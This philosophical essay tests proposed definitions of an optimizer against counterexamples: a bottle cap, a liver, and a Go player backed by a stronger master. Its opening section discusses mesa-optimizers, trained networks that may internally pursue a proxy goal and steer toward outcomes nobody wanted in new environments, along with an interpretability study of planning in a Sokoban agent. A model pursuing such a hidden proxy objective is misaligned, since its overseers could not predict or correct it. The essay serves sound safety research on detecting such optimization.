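# Bottle caps and other passive constraints as test cases for definitions of an optimizer

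## Why anyone needs a definition that excludes a bottle cap

Water in an open bottle eventually evaporates or spills, and a screw cap mostly prevents this. Few people would say that the cap *optimizes* anything, because it is just a stiff piece of plastic in a useful place. Yet some proposed definitions of optimization imply that the cap is an optimizer. This has made it a standard test case in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to define agents and optimization precisely.

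In computer science, an optimization algorithm takes an objective function (a rule that gives each candidate a score) and looks for the candidate with the best score. Engineers optimize a factory when they raise its output for a given cost. Both uses are clear because someone has specified the objective. But people also call physical things optimizers, such as a cell or a trained neural network. A cell doesn't come with an objective function, so anyone who calls it an optimizer has to say what makes it one.

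### What Filan wanted a definition for

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published the bottle cap example in a 2018 blog post after it came up in a conversation with Abram Demski, who works in the same field. He raised it because he worried that people would write code containing an optimizer without noticing. He illustrated this with deep reinforcement learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts a neural network until it earns high reward in some environment. The resulting network is a controller, which takes in an observation and returns an action. The controller might choose its actions by running its own optimization, scored by a metric that rose and fell with the reward during training. Pursuing the metric would then look the same as pursuing the reward. In a new environment where the two no longer rose and fell together, the controller could steer events toward outcomes nobody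 wanted.

In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and several colleagues named such a controller a "mesa-optimizer". Hubinger explained the term to Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) by contrasting it with meta-optimization, in which a programmer puts a second optimizer on top of the first. A mesa-optimizer instead appears a level below the first optimizer, inside the network that the first is training.

Filan wanted a criterion that we could apply to a program's source code before running it. This rules out a popular definition of an optimizer as anything we can predict only by assuming that it does nearly as well as possible on some objective. Anyone who has the code can work out the program's behaviour mechanically, without that assumption.

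The worry was hypothetical in 2018 and is less so now. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Although the training method gave the network no planning routine, they found that 59 of its internal channels represented its future moves. They also found mechanisms that extend paths forward from a box and backward from a target, and cut off paths that hit a wall. Wiping the stored contents of those channels at each step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. The network's internal scoring also differed harmlessly from its reward, since training subtracted 0.1 for every step and the path channels include no such penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, but leave open whether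 modern AI agents optimize a goal internally. Their evidence concerns one small architecture, with the main findings repeated in four further training runs. Finding it took a great deal of manual inspection and required knowing what to look for, which a definition provides.

### A ball, a plank and a building crew

A ball in a valley is enough to introduce the few terms that recur in every case below. The example comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which contains the best-known alternative to the definitions that Filan criticized.

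The *configuration space* is the set of all system states that the analysis allows, which here are the positions and velocities the ball could have in and around the valley. The *target set* is the set of resting places at the bottom, where the ball ends up if left alone. The *basin of attraction* is the set of configurations from which the ball gets there, which means anywhere inside the rim. A ball that starts beyond the rim rolls somewhere else or doesn't roll at all. The target set T lies inside the basin B, which lies inside the configuration space X, and the interesting systems are those where T is much smaller than B. A *perturbation* is an outside change to the state while the system is running. The ball still ends at the bottom if someone kicks it when it is halfway down, but not if someone carves it into a cube.

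A plank laid across the slope stops the ball halfway. The plank is a *passive constraint*: it limits what can happen by its shape and rigidity, without sensing, choosing or supplying energy. Flint adds a robot to get the ball to the bottom. A sufficiently capable robot lifts the ball over the plank, so the system with the robot reaches its target under perturbations that would defeat gravity alone. With or without the robot, Flint calls the valley and ball an *optimizing system*, a whole system that tends toward a small set of configurations from a larger set, despite perturbations. He treats the difference as one of degree, with the robot making the system a stronger one. A bottle cap seems much more like the plank than like the robot.

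In ordinary speech, people confuse being part of an optimizing system, being an optimizer, and being a product of optimization. Another of Flint's examples shows the difference. He imagines a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks out a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. The crew, bricks and blueprint together form an optimizing system. The crew is the *optimizer* because it does the optimizing, while a brick is part of the system but optimizes nothing. The finished house is a *product* of optimization, and once the crew has gone home, there is no reason to think that it optimizes anything either. The cap is obviously a product of optimization, since somebody designed it to hold water in, but this is evidence that the designer optimized, not that the cap does.

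An optimizing system need not contain an optimizer. Flint's example is a tree, which grows toward a fairly predictable shape and recovers from damage, although no part of it optimizes the rest. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper on how to find the agents in a causal model, notes that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. *Optimizer*, by the research group Dovetail, suggests comparing two states of a system that differ only in one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence for calling the region an optimizer. To use this procedure, somebody must already have settled which courses of events count as optimization.

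Most proposed definitions of an optimizer belong to one of three families. Under an *improvement-based* definition, something is an optimizer if an objective scores much higher with it than without it, or than by chance. A *convergence-based* definition, such as Flint's, requires a tendency to reach a target set from a larger basin despite perturbations. A *search-based* definition requires an internal search over options, scored by an objective the system itself represents. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 version of the search-based definition.

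Researchers are still proposing new definitions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes a probability distribution p over states of the world, a function g that scores those states, and a number k ≥ 0 for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the map returns p itself. The expected value of g never falls as k rises, and it approaches the highest value g can take as k goes to infinity. This is a clear way to reason about what strong optimization would do to the world, but it is little help in deciding whether a bottle cap is an optimizer, because one would first have to say what it means to increase a cap's k. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) defines agency and gives the mesa-optimizer problem as its motivation.

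### Counterexamples, and the opinions behind them

We can test a definition by applying it to something people already have a firm opinion about. A *false positive* is a non-optimizer that the definition includes, as the improvement-based family does with Filan's bottle cap. A *false negative* is an optimizer that the definition excludes. Filan later gave an example for the same family in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*: a Go player who thinks hard about every move while a stronger player stands ready to take over. When someone inspects trained controllers, a false negative means that a dangerous controller passes inspection. False positives also matter, because a test that flags every rigid object gives the inspector no information.

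The method depends entirely on prior opinion, which people can revise. Dovetail does so for the ball in the valley, which it counts as optimizing. An *attractor* is a set of states that a system moves toward from nearby states, and most attempts at a definition count anything with an attractor as optimizing, however dull. Dovetail accepts this result in *Defining optimization* and reserves the word "agents" for the interesting cases. It keeps the ordinary opinion that a bottle cap is not an optimizer. That may well be the right place to draw the line, but it is a judgement, and anyone who accepts that a rolling ball optimizes should explain why a cap does not.

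One commenter on Filan's post went further and argued that optimizers exist only in the mind of a person who anthropomorphizes something. The commenter compared bubbles in boiling water to bacteria. A bubble forms, follows a pressure gradient, grows, sometimes splits, and ends at the surface, much as a bacterium follows a sugar gradient, grows, divides and dies. Yet few people see the bubble as alive. The commenter thought this was because we know the physics of bubbles and can make them at will, and that bacteria would stop looking like agents too if we understood them equally well. A reply in the same thread offered a counterexample, UCB, which is a short algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. One can understand it down to the physical level and build it at will, and it still looks like an optimization algorithm. This seems to refute the idea that optimizers vanish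 once we understand them, but not the weaker claim that whether something counts as an optimizer depends on how an observer chooses to describe it.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a claim of this weaker kind about agency, roughly a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. Goals are the clearest example. An observer can read a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling out such readings requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

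Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how researchers measure goals. One existing measure counts behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by supposing that the system optimizes some utility function. The usual example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as its most random behaviour. They admit that the measure may already exclude the stone, since it gives no credit for a utility that the system cannot affect. In other cases, they argue, the result depends on how the researcher sets up the model, so the measure shows how well a model fits a system and is not objective. They also doubt that examining a system's internals would help. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks,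 each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier, given only the raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying the task. This is weak evidence against Filan's hope of detecting optimization from a system's internals, because the networks were toy classifiers and the Sokoban researchers made some progress by studying activations and the structure of the weights together.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that on the frame-dependent view agency could no longer serve as an objective feature of a system. This is a drawback of the view but hardly refutes it. They propose a condition on mechanism instead. A system can have agency only if its rules change with its own past activity, which excludes systems that react without memory and systems that have memory but transform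 their inputs by fixed rules. A bottle cap clearly fails this condition. A program that Flint describes, which finds the square root of two by making small corrections to a guess according to a fixed rule, appears to fail it too, yet that program is an optimization algorithm if anything is. The condition would therefore produce a false negative as a test for optimizers, but Kagan and colleagues propose it only for agency.

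Frame-dependence is less of a problem for Filan's purpose than it first seems. People can still use a verdict that is relative to a frame if they agree on the frame before they look inside the program. The difficulty is what to base the agreement on. Abel and colleagues mention one candidate, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to choose the frame that best helps to predict or explain the system. But this is close to the criterion that Filan had already rejected for anyone who has the source code.

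### The state of the question in 2026

No definition has won general acceptance. Dovetail reports in *Defining optimization* that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it but have struggled to define it. Alex Altair, who wrote Dovetail's wiki, asks readers in *About this wiki* to treat its statements about optimization as opinion, since most researchers would agree on few claims in the field. Dovetail's list of difficult cases includes the bottle cap, attractors, trivial targets and ergodic systems. The trivial target is the worry that any outcome can be called the thing the system was optimizing for. Dovetail doesn't consider this worry serious but wants a good definition to resolve it. The states of an ergodic system eventually spread over the whole space, so any optimization in it can only be temporary. Dovetail also cautions, in a point that bears on Filan's project,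 that a formal definition might settle in principle whether a system optimizes without giving a workable way to find out, so the group is also looking for approximate methods.

Nothing more recent has settled the question. The 2026 forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* asked whether there is an accepted threshold or whether the distinction depends on the observer. The respondent called it "kind of an open research question", suggested that things are more optimizer-like the more reliably they converge on a target from different starting points and despite obstacles, and recommended Filan's post and Flint's essay.

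A bottle cap is a problem even for careful informal descriptions of optimization. Dovetail's *Optimization* summarizes optimization as something that "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space". Water from an uncapped bottle can end up almost anywhere, while a cap restricts it to the smaller region inside the bottle. Only the word "steers" could exclude the cap from this description, and that word is still undefined.

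## A screw cap judged by the difference it makes

Filan's post attacks an improvement-based definition, under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or were doing something else at random. A lid screwed onto a bottle of water meets this definition if the objective is to keep water in the bottle, since much less would stay there if the lid were missing, loose or had a hole in it. The definition therefore implies that the lid is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is false, and the definition therefore wrong, because the lid is only a rigid object that an optimizer designed. He credits Demski with the example, and according to a comment in a later discussion, Demski's share of the credit is somewhere between half and all.

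The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone will deny that lids keep water in. A later forum writer accepted that the cap "in some sense" wants the water to stay, but admitted some frustration at how general this makes the idea of wanting. The remaining option is to argue that Filan's summary leaves out part of the proposed definitions, and that the full definitions don't apply to the cap. Filan means the summary to cover definitions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld.

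### Yudkowsky's measure in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes quantifying optimization by how small a target a process has hit. The calculation needs a *preference ordering*, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a *baseline*, which assigns each outcome the probability it would have without optimization. If there are finitely many outcomes, the baseline can give them equal probability.

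Let p be the baseline probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) gives the example of p = 1/1000, which is about 10 bits. Each additional bit means p is half as large. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the probabilities are usually tiny. Someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

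Filan's summary fits this measure only loosely, because the formula takes an outcome, an ordering and a baseline but doesn't refer to the thing that supposedly did the optimizing. A wiki summary that a forum reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) is closer to Filan's version, since it is about how improbable the goals would be "if that process were not present". Removing only the cap is different from removing all optimization, because the bottle's thirsty owner may still put a hand over it or find another cap. The cap could therefore make little difference under the wiki's version even where the water's staying put is very improbable under Yudkowsky's.

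Filan also speaks of "much higher values", but an ordering contains no values. It ranks a full bottle above a half-full one without showing how much better it is. Yudkowsky's measure uses the rarity of an outcome instead of the size of the gain, and the two don't always match. Losing a single drop barely matters to the bottle's owner, but it can lower the measure by many bits.

### Ten molecules of water

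Suppose a capped one-litre bottle stands in a sealed room of 1,000 litres, a volume that includes the bottle. The only water in the room is ten molecules of vapour, all inside the bottle, and the preference ordering ranks a state higher the more molecules are inside. For the baseline, suppose that each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, whatever the others do. Each one is then in the bottle with probability 1/1000, and all ten are with probability

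(1/1000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

No state ranks higher than this one, so p is 10⁻³⁰ and the score is log₂(10³⁰), or about 99.7 bits. A chess player who picks the best of 32 legal moves scores 5 bits, so it would take twenty such moves to match the cap.

If one molecule gets out, the score drops from 99.7 bits to 86.4, because states with at least nine molecules inside are about ten thousand times as probable as the state with all ten. With only five inside, the score is 41.9 bits. These scores depend on the owner's preference ordering. If the owner cares only whether all ten are inside, losing one molecule reduces the score to zero.

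The number of molecules and the baseline matter even more. Every row below describes the same bottle with all the molecules inside it.

| Molecules | Baseline | Chance that each is inside | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere in 1,000 litres | 1/1000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | anywhere in 1,000 litres | 1/1000 | 99.7 |
| 100 | anywhere in 1,000 litres | 1/1000 | 996.6 |
| 10 | anywhere in 10 litres | 1/10 | 33.2 |
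| 10 | anywhere in 10,000 litres | 1/10,000 | 132.9 |
| 10 | the bottle has only just been open | 9/10 (an invented figure) | 1.5 |
| 10 | the cap is on and seals perfectly | 1 | 0 |

Each molecule adds the same number of bits, so the score grows in proportion to the amount of vapour. A litre of humid air holds about 10²⁰ water molecules, which would give an ordinary bottle cap a score of about 10²¹ bits. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. The cap supports this complaint, since its score rises by a third when someone moves the bottle into a room ten times as large.

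Several of these baselines are reasonable. The uniform one describes where the molecules would be long after someone took the cap off, and the 9/10 baseline describes where they would be shortly afterwards. The last row gives zero because its baseline already includes the cap, and an observer who knows the bottle is capped might well use that baseline. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* assumes "a well-justified prior" over the possible states. The physics of an uncapped bottle justifies such a prior only once someone has decided that the cap is the thing being tested and how long to wait.

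The score also depends on how the observer divides up the states. Suppose someone records only how many molecules are inside, from none to ten, and treats those eleven cases as equally likely. All ten inside then scores 3.5 bits. If the only cases are "all inside" and "not all inside", again equally likely, it scores 1 bit. In *A universal score for optimizers*, levin (2018) proposed a related measure that compares an agent's action with random action. AlexMennen commented that it has the same problem, because merging several very similar actions into one changes the agent's score even if the agent does nothing different. AlexMennen also objected that the score depends only on the order of the agent's preferences, not their strength.

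People can still use the measure to compare two caps, or two chess programs, on equal terms if they fix a baseline and a list of states. But the roughly 100 bits depend on the bottle, the room and the observer's assumptions together, and are no reason to think that anything inside the cap is optimizing.

Yudkowsky does say that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimization process that produced it. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this considers only how improbable the outcome is without optimization, when it should consider how much more probable optimization makes it. If every optimizer in some domain achieves at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is good and applies directly to the cap. A rigid cap keeps all ten molecules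 inside with probability close to 1, whether it wants nothing or somehow wants them there. Because the outcome is about equally probable in both cases, it gives us no reason to prefer the second explanation.

### Oesterheld's inference from an object to a goal

Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. Applying it requires knowing which things have preferences and what those preferences are. Economists usually start with a list of people and their utility functions, but a purely physical model of the world contains no such list. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) therefore looked for a rule that takes any physical object and returns its probable goals.

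His model world is made of cells, each in one of finitely many states, that change together by a fixed rule. An object is a pattern of states across a finite group of cells. A utility function u assigns a number to each possible history of the whole world. The probability that u is the goal of an object s existing at time i follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i).

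P(s at i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose to have s exist at time i. P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the object, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. This penalizes goals written to fit the object, such as the goal that a cap of exactly this shape should sit in exactly this place.

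To apply the formula to a bottle cap, suppose a million different small objects could sit in the neck of the bottle and a thousand of them would seal it. An agent who wants the water kept in picks one of those thousand at random, so it picks this particular cap with probability 1/1,000. An agent who doesn't care picks any of the million at random, so it picks this cap with probability 1/1,000,000. Finding the cap there multiplies the odds of "keep the water in" over "don't care" by a thousand, which is about 10 bits. This is Yudkowsky's calculation with objects in place of outcomes. If 900,000 of the million objects would seal the bottle, the factor falls to about 1.1, because an agent who didn't care would very probably have picked one that worked.

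This part of Oesterheld's definition fits Filan's summary well. An object gets credit for a goal if it serves that goal better than most things that could have been there instead. For the same reason, Oesterheld excludes a tendency like rising entropy, which occurs with or without the object.

Filan's summary leaves out how Oesterheld understands the word "goal". Oesterheld admits that an object's "true intentions" don't really exist in a physical world, so he treats "u is the goal of the object" and "maximizing u was the goal of an entity that chose the object" as the same claim. The second claim is true of a bottle cap, because somebody chose it to keep the water in, but Filan objects that the first is false. The cap is therefore a counterexample to treating the two as equivalent, and a person could still accept the rest of the formula as a way to work out what the designer wanted.

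Oesterheld has some reason not to separate the claims. He wants to add up welfare over every object in the world without first sorting the objects into agents and non-agents, and he relies on the irrelevant ones to come out as "don't care". A bottle cap seems to be a problem for this approach because it suits such a simple goal so well. How far it departs from "don't care" depends on the prior, which Oesterheld says is ultimately subjective.

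### Whether a simpler description excludes the cap

Filan concedes that the cap "isn't an incredibly compelling counterexample", because Yudkowsky sets two conditions beyond a high score for calling something an optimizer. First, stating what the supposed optimizer wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of that statement. Second, there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads, where "it always lands heads" is enough without adding that the coin *wants* to.

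The cap fails the second condition. If we describe it as a stiff, watertight disc with a thread, we can predict that the water will stay in while the cap is on, that the cap will lie on the table if someone unscrews it, and that it will seal a bottle of acid just as well. If we instead describe it as something that wants water in the bottle, the description is longer and gets only the first prediction right. The others either don't follow or are wrong.

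This condition concerns the competing description, not the goal. A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* suggests dealing with trivial targets by accepting only simple goals. That would not exclude the cap, since keeping water in a bottle is about as simple as a goal can be. Oesterheld's prior also favours simple goals, but his formula never compares "it has this goal" with "it is a rigid disc", so the cap is a problem for his definition but not for Yudkowsky's full one.

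Filan is still uncomfortable with the defence. He thinks a system can be suboptimal in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code and still count as an optimizer. Consider a program that plans delivery routes by generating thousands of candidates and keeping the shortest. Suppose the code takes 5,000 bits to write down and "it picks the shortest route" takes 500. If the program works perfectly, the shorter description predicts every route, and the program counts as an optimizer. Now suppose a bug makes it miss the shortest route on 400 of its next 1,000 deliveries, and correcting each wrong prediction takes 20 bits. The description in terms of a goal now takes 500 + 400 × 20 = 8,500 bits, which is longer than the code. The program therefore no longer counts as an optimizer by this test, although it still generates candidates and keeps the shortest one it finds.

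Somebody defending Yudkowsky could answer that the goal should change to fit the bug. If the program ignores certain bridges, "it picks the shortest route that avoids these bridges" might take 600 bits to state and again predict everything the program does. This is a fair answer for bugs that are simple to describe, but it doesn't help with the ones Filan has in mind, which have no description shorter than the code itself. It also implies that the program perfectly optimizes a strange goal, when it is more natural to say that it optimizes the ordinary goal badly.

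A perfect program may also have trouble counting as an optimizer. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, someone brought up a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position. The commenter argued that if water running downhill needs no optimization because its course is easy to work out, then neither does playing checkers. Another replied that it would be very odd to stop calling something an optimization problem once somebody has solved it. Yudkowsky accepts that his conditions depend on what the observer knows. He writes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to describe a human as wanting things, because it could predict the human's brain like the moving parts of a machine.

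With this defence, Yudkowsky's full definition excludes the bottle cap, but only because the cap is easy for us to describe. A clever enough observer would have to exclude a person for the same reason. The defence also doesn't help an inspector who already has the program's code. Filan responded in the post by adding his liver as a second counterexample, since it is hard to describe.

### "Downstream from an optimizer"

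Yudkowsky's essay places things like bottle caps in the category of "optimized" objects. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which is useful for reaching people's goals even if nobody values the car for its own sake. A commenter on Filan's post proposed to repair the improvement-based definition by using it to test for products of optimization instead of optimizers. If a system passes the test for some objective, we should then conclude only that it is *downstream from an optimizer* of that objective.

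For the cap this gives the right answer. The cap keeps the water in, and this is because someone wanted the water kept in.

Filan agreed that the point was important but gave a counterexample to the repaired definition. There would be far fewer Holiday Inns if the earth had no crust, so by that definition the crust is downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. So is natural selection, without which there would be no guests. He added that his liver would be downstream from an optimizer of his income. A thing can make a difference to an outcome without anybody having produced it for the sake of that outcome.

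The commenter then added a condition, that the system must come after the optimizer in the chain of causes. This excludes the crust, which formed billions of years before anyone wanted a hotel, and the commenter expected that further conditions would be needed. But the definition now depends mostly on this condition. Suppose a stone rolls into the neck of a discarded bottle and seals rainwater inside. The stone makes the same difference as a cap, and on a uniform baseline the water's staying put scores just as many bits. To conclude that the stone is not downstream from an optimizer, we have to know its history and whether anything in that history was an optimizer, which is the question the definition was meant to answer.

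Filan thought the idea of a subgoal might help. Sealing bottles is a subgoal of someone who wants to store water, whereas forming a planet's crust was never a subgoal of building hotels. He thought that "subgoal" is really about computation, so working out what it means might lead to an account of optimization based on what a system computes, though he didn't provide one.

Another commenter proposed asking whether the designer could do the job as well without running the same process. Nobody can play Go as well as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, without running AlphaZero's algorithm, but a person could hold a hand over a bottle. This test doesn't quite separate the two cases, because a hand leaks and gets tired. In practice, people can't keep water in a bottle for a year as well as a cap can unless they use something very like a cap.

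Yudkowsky's passing comparison between Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and its programmers is more useful here. The programmers optimized once, when they wrote the program, while Deep Blue has to optimize each game separately. The designer of a bottle cap also optimizes once, and the same design then seals millions of bottles, but the cap has no further optimization to do on each one. Deep Blue and the cap are both "downstream from an optimizer", so that description doesn't distinguish them. It would also fit every neural network that Filan might want to inspect, since a training procedure produced them all, whether or not they then did any optimization of their own.

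## A liver, and a Go player with a stronger player behind him

If Filan's liver stopped working, he would die and stop earning. His bank balance is therefore much higher with the liver than without it, so the liver is optimizing it under the improvement-based definition. Filan thinks this is plainly false. He needed this example as well as the bottle cap because a liver can't be described as briefly as the cap can ("a stiff disc with a thread").

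The description in terms of money is also surprisingly good. Filan points out that, if the rest of his body works as it does now, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. Someone who knew his body in detail could therefore predict a lot about the liver by assuming that it does whatever is best for his bank balance. Filan considers the ordinary description, that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion, more correct but less precise. One commenter couldn't see why it was less precise. It is probably because the ordinary description lists the kinds of work a liver does but not how much of each it does or when, while the assumption about money would determine those details too.

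So the simpler-description defence, which excluded the cap, doesn't exclude the liver. The example has a gap, though, because "It does whatever keeps him healthy" is just as short as the statement about money and would still be accurate if he retired. Yudkowsky's conditions compare a goal with descriptions that don't mention optimization, so they don't provide a rule for choosing between goals. Someone who wanted to rescue the definition could add one.

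### From the liver to the bank account

A commenter on Filan's post proposed such a rule, based on *mediation*. The liver affects the bank account only through the person's health, so the commenter thought it better to regard the liver as optimizing health.

We can check this by holding one link in the chain fixed. Suppose a machine did the liver's work so well that Filan stayed exactly as healthy without the organ. His income would stay the same. Suppose instead that his employer paid his full salary however ill he was, and even after he died. His income would no longer depend on his liver, but his health still would. The liver affects his income through his health, and only because people pay him to work.

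But we could repeat the argument for health. The liver affects health only through the chemistry of the body, and it affects that chemistry only through particular reactions in its cells. The commenter saw that without some limit, we could only ever call an object a maximizer of its own specific physical effects. The proposed limit is a penalty for complicated goals, with complexity measured in the concepts the observer already has. Most people would have to learn a great deal to follow what a liver does in detail, so for them "health" is a good place to stop. A medical scientist already knows the details and would stop at a more direct effect of the liver. They would then give different answers about what the liver optimizes, and neither answer would be wrong.

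Mediation also causes trouble with real optimizers, because they nearly always work through intermediate steps. A salesman on commission affects his income only through his sales, so by the same argument he is optimizing sales and not income. But if the firm stopped paying commission on one product, he would switch to selling another, and if it stopped paying him altogether, he would leave.

A second commenter in the same thread handles this better. They suggested that the bank account compactly summarizes what the brain is aiming at, even when we express those aims as specific physical effects, but that health is a better summary of what the liver does. The salesman's phone calls and his letter of resignation have little in common except that each leaves him better off. Health already accounts for everything the liver does, so we don't need his bank account to explain it.

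We can't tell from either remark whether a thing is optimizing. Applying mediation to the bottle cap changes the candidate goal from "keeps the water in" to "keeps the neck blocked", but the cap is still a rigid disc. Mediation helps us choose among goals once we have another reason to think a thing has one.

Another commenter suggested what that reason might be. An optimizer should sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and use what it senses to act so that some objective tends to rise. The cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses the blood, which is a very poor proxy for the bank account. If a thief emptied Filan's account while he slept, his liver would keep working as before. This definition gives the answer Filan wanted for both examples, regardless of how much medicine the observer knows.

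### Flint's answer and Filan's reply

Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimizer. In *The ground of optimization*, he considers a system made up of a person who works for money, the whole human economy and the rest of the world. The basin of attraction contains the configurations in which a healthy person, with a healthy liver, wants to make money. The target set contains those in which this person has a high bank balance. Flint notes that there is no highest possible balance, so the system can keep moving toward higher balances without reaching a final state. He counts it as an optimizing system because the person can get around a fairly wide range of obstacles to earning money.

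He expects Filan to agree with that much and to ask again about the liver. He answers that we can identify the liver as necessary to the system, but that we can't in general pick out one part as doing the optimizing. He compares looking for such a part to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting", or whether a fuel pump, without which a car would stop, is the true engine of the car's movement. He recommends dissolving the concept of an optimizer and asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system.

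Filan replied that a liver clearly *is* an optimizer, because it does its tasks fairly reliably and helps keep conditions in the body stable. He had only denied that it optimizes his income. In Filan's view, the liver differs from the cap, which optimizes nothing, and the improvement-based definition is wrong about what the liver optimizes.

Filan asked whether one part has one particular objective, and Flint changed the question by answering that the person and the economy together tend toward a high bank balance. The comparison with a car counts against Flint, because a car has an engine and any mechanic can tell it from the fuel pump, even though the car needs both to run. Orbiting is different, because a planet and a star both move around their common centre of mass and neither has a special role. The liver seems much more like the pump. We can say that the body needs it to earn money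 and that the pursuit of money happens elsewhere, mostly in the brain.

The answer also wouldn't help the inspector Filan had in mind, who wants to know whether a trained controller is optimizing and for what. The inspector would learn nothing about the controller from hearing that it forms an optimizing system with the company that runs it and the rest of the economy.

Yet Flint's definition can answer Filan's question if we draw a smaller boundary. Suppose the system is the liver and the rest of the body, and the perturbation is a large dose of sugar. The liver takes up some of the excess and stores it, and blood sugar falls back toward its usual range. If the perturbation is instead a large withdrawal from the person's bank account, nothing in that system brings the money back. Flint still has a point, because the liver responds partly to hormones from the pancreas, so it is hard to say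 that the liver alone regulates blood sugar. But we can still answer Filan by saying that the liver helps to regulate blood sugar and does nothing to regulate the bank account.

Combining Flint's definition with the old idea of removing a part doesn't give this answer. A commenter on his essay proposed that an object solves a task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task's target. A person without a liver can't pursue money for long, and adding a liver restores the pursuit, so by this definition the liver solves the task of making money. Dovetail's suggestion of comparing two states that differ in only one region has the same problem, because a state with a working liver leads to earning and the same state with a ruined liver doesn't. Both proposals replace the objective with a test of the whole system, but they still credit the part with everything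 that depends on it.

A better test is whether changing the part would *redirect* the system. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change would make it tend toward a different target set. If Filan decided to give up money and become a monk, the same body would start working toward a different end, and the change would be in his brain. Small changes to his liver would either make no difference or make him ill. This suggests that the brain has a special role in the pursuit of money, which is the kind of distinction Flint was reluctant to draw for the liver. The test wouldn't pick out a part in every case. Flint's tree has a copy of its instructions in every cell, so changing one cell wouldn't redirect its growth.

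### The master behind the player's shoulder

The liver is a false positive because it makes a large difference to something it isn't optimizing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added a false negative and took its structure from moral philosophy.

The philosopher Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. The principle seems obvious because we usually think of cases such as hypnosis, where the same thing makes a person act and leaves him no alternative. Frankfurt separated the two by imagining a man called Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and then receives a threat so severe that any reasonable person would give in. Jones would have given in too, but he acts on his earlier decision, uninfluenced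 by the threat.

Frankfurt changed the example because someone could object that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the punishment. In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force the decision by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never acts. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, whose presence made no difference to why he acted.

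In Filan's version, he is playing Go fairly well. He imagines what would happen after various moves and chooses those that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan vanishes, dies or starts playing really bad moves, Shin will take over and play better than Filan could. None of this happens, so Filan plays the whole game himself.

Suppose Filan's side wins 70% of the time when he plays (an invented figure). The difference he makes depends on who would replace him.

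| Who would take over | Chance of winning without Filan | Difference Filan makes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | +70 points |
| A beginner | 20% | +50 points |
| Someone exactly as good as Filan | 70% | 0 |
| Shin Jinseo | 99% | −29 points |

Filan has the same thoughts and plays the same moves in every row. With Shin behind him, the improvement-based definition implies that he isn't optimizing for a win, and it would count him as an optimizer for a loss if we applied it to losing instead. Rearranging him at random has the same effect as removing him, because Shin steps in either way.

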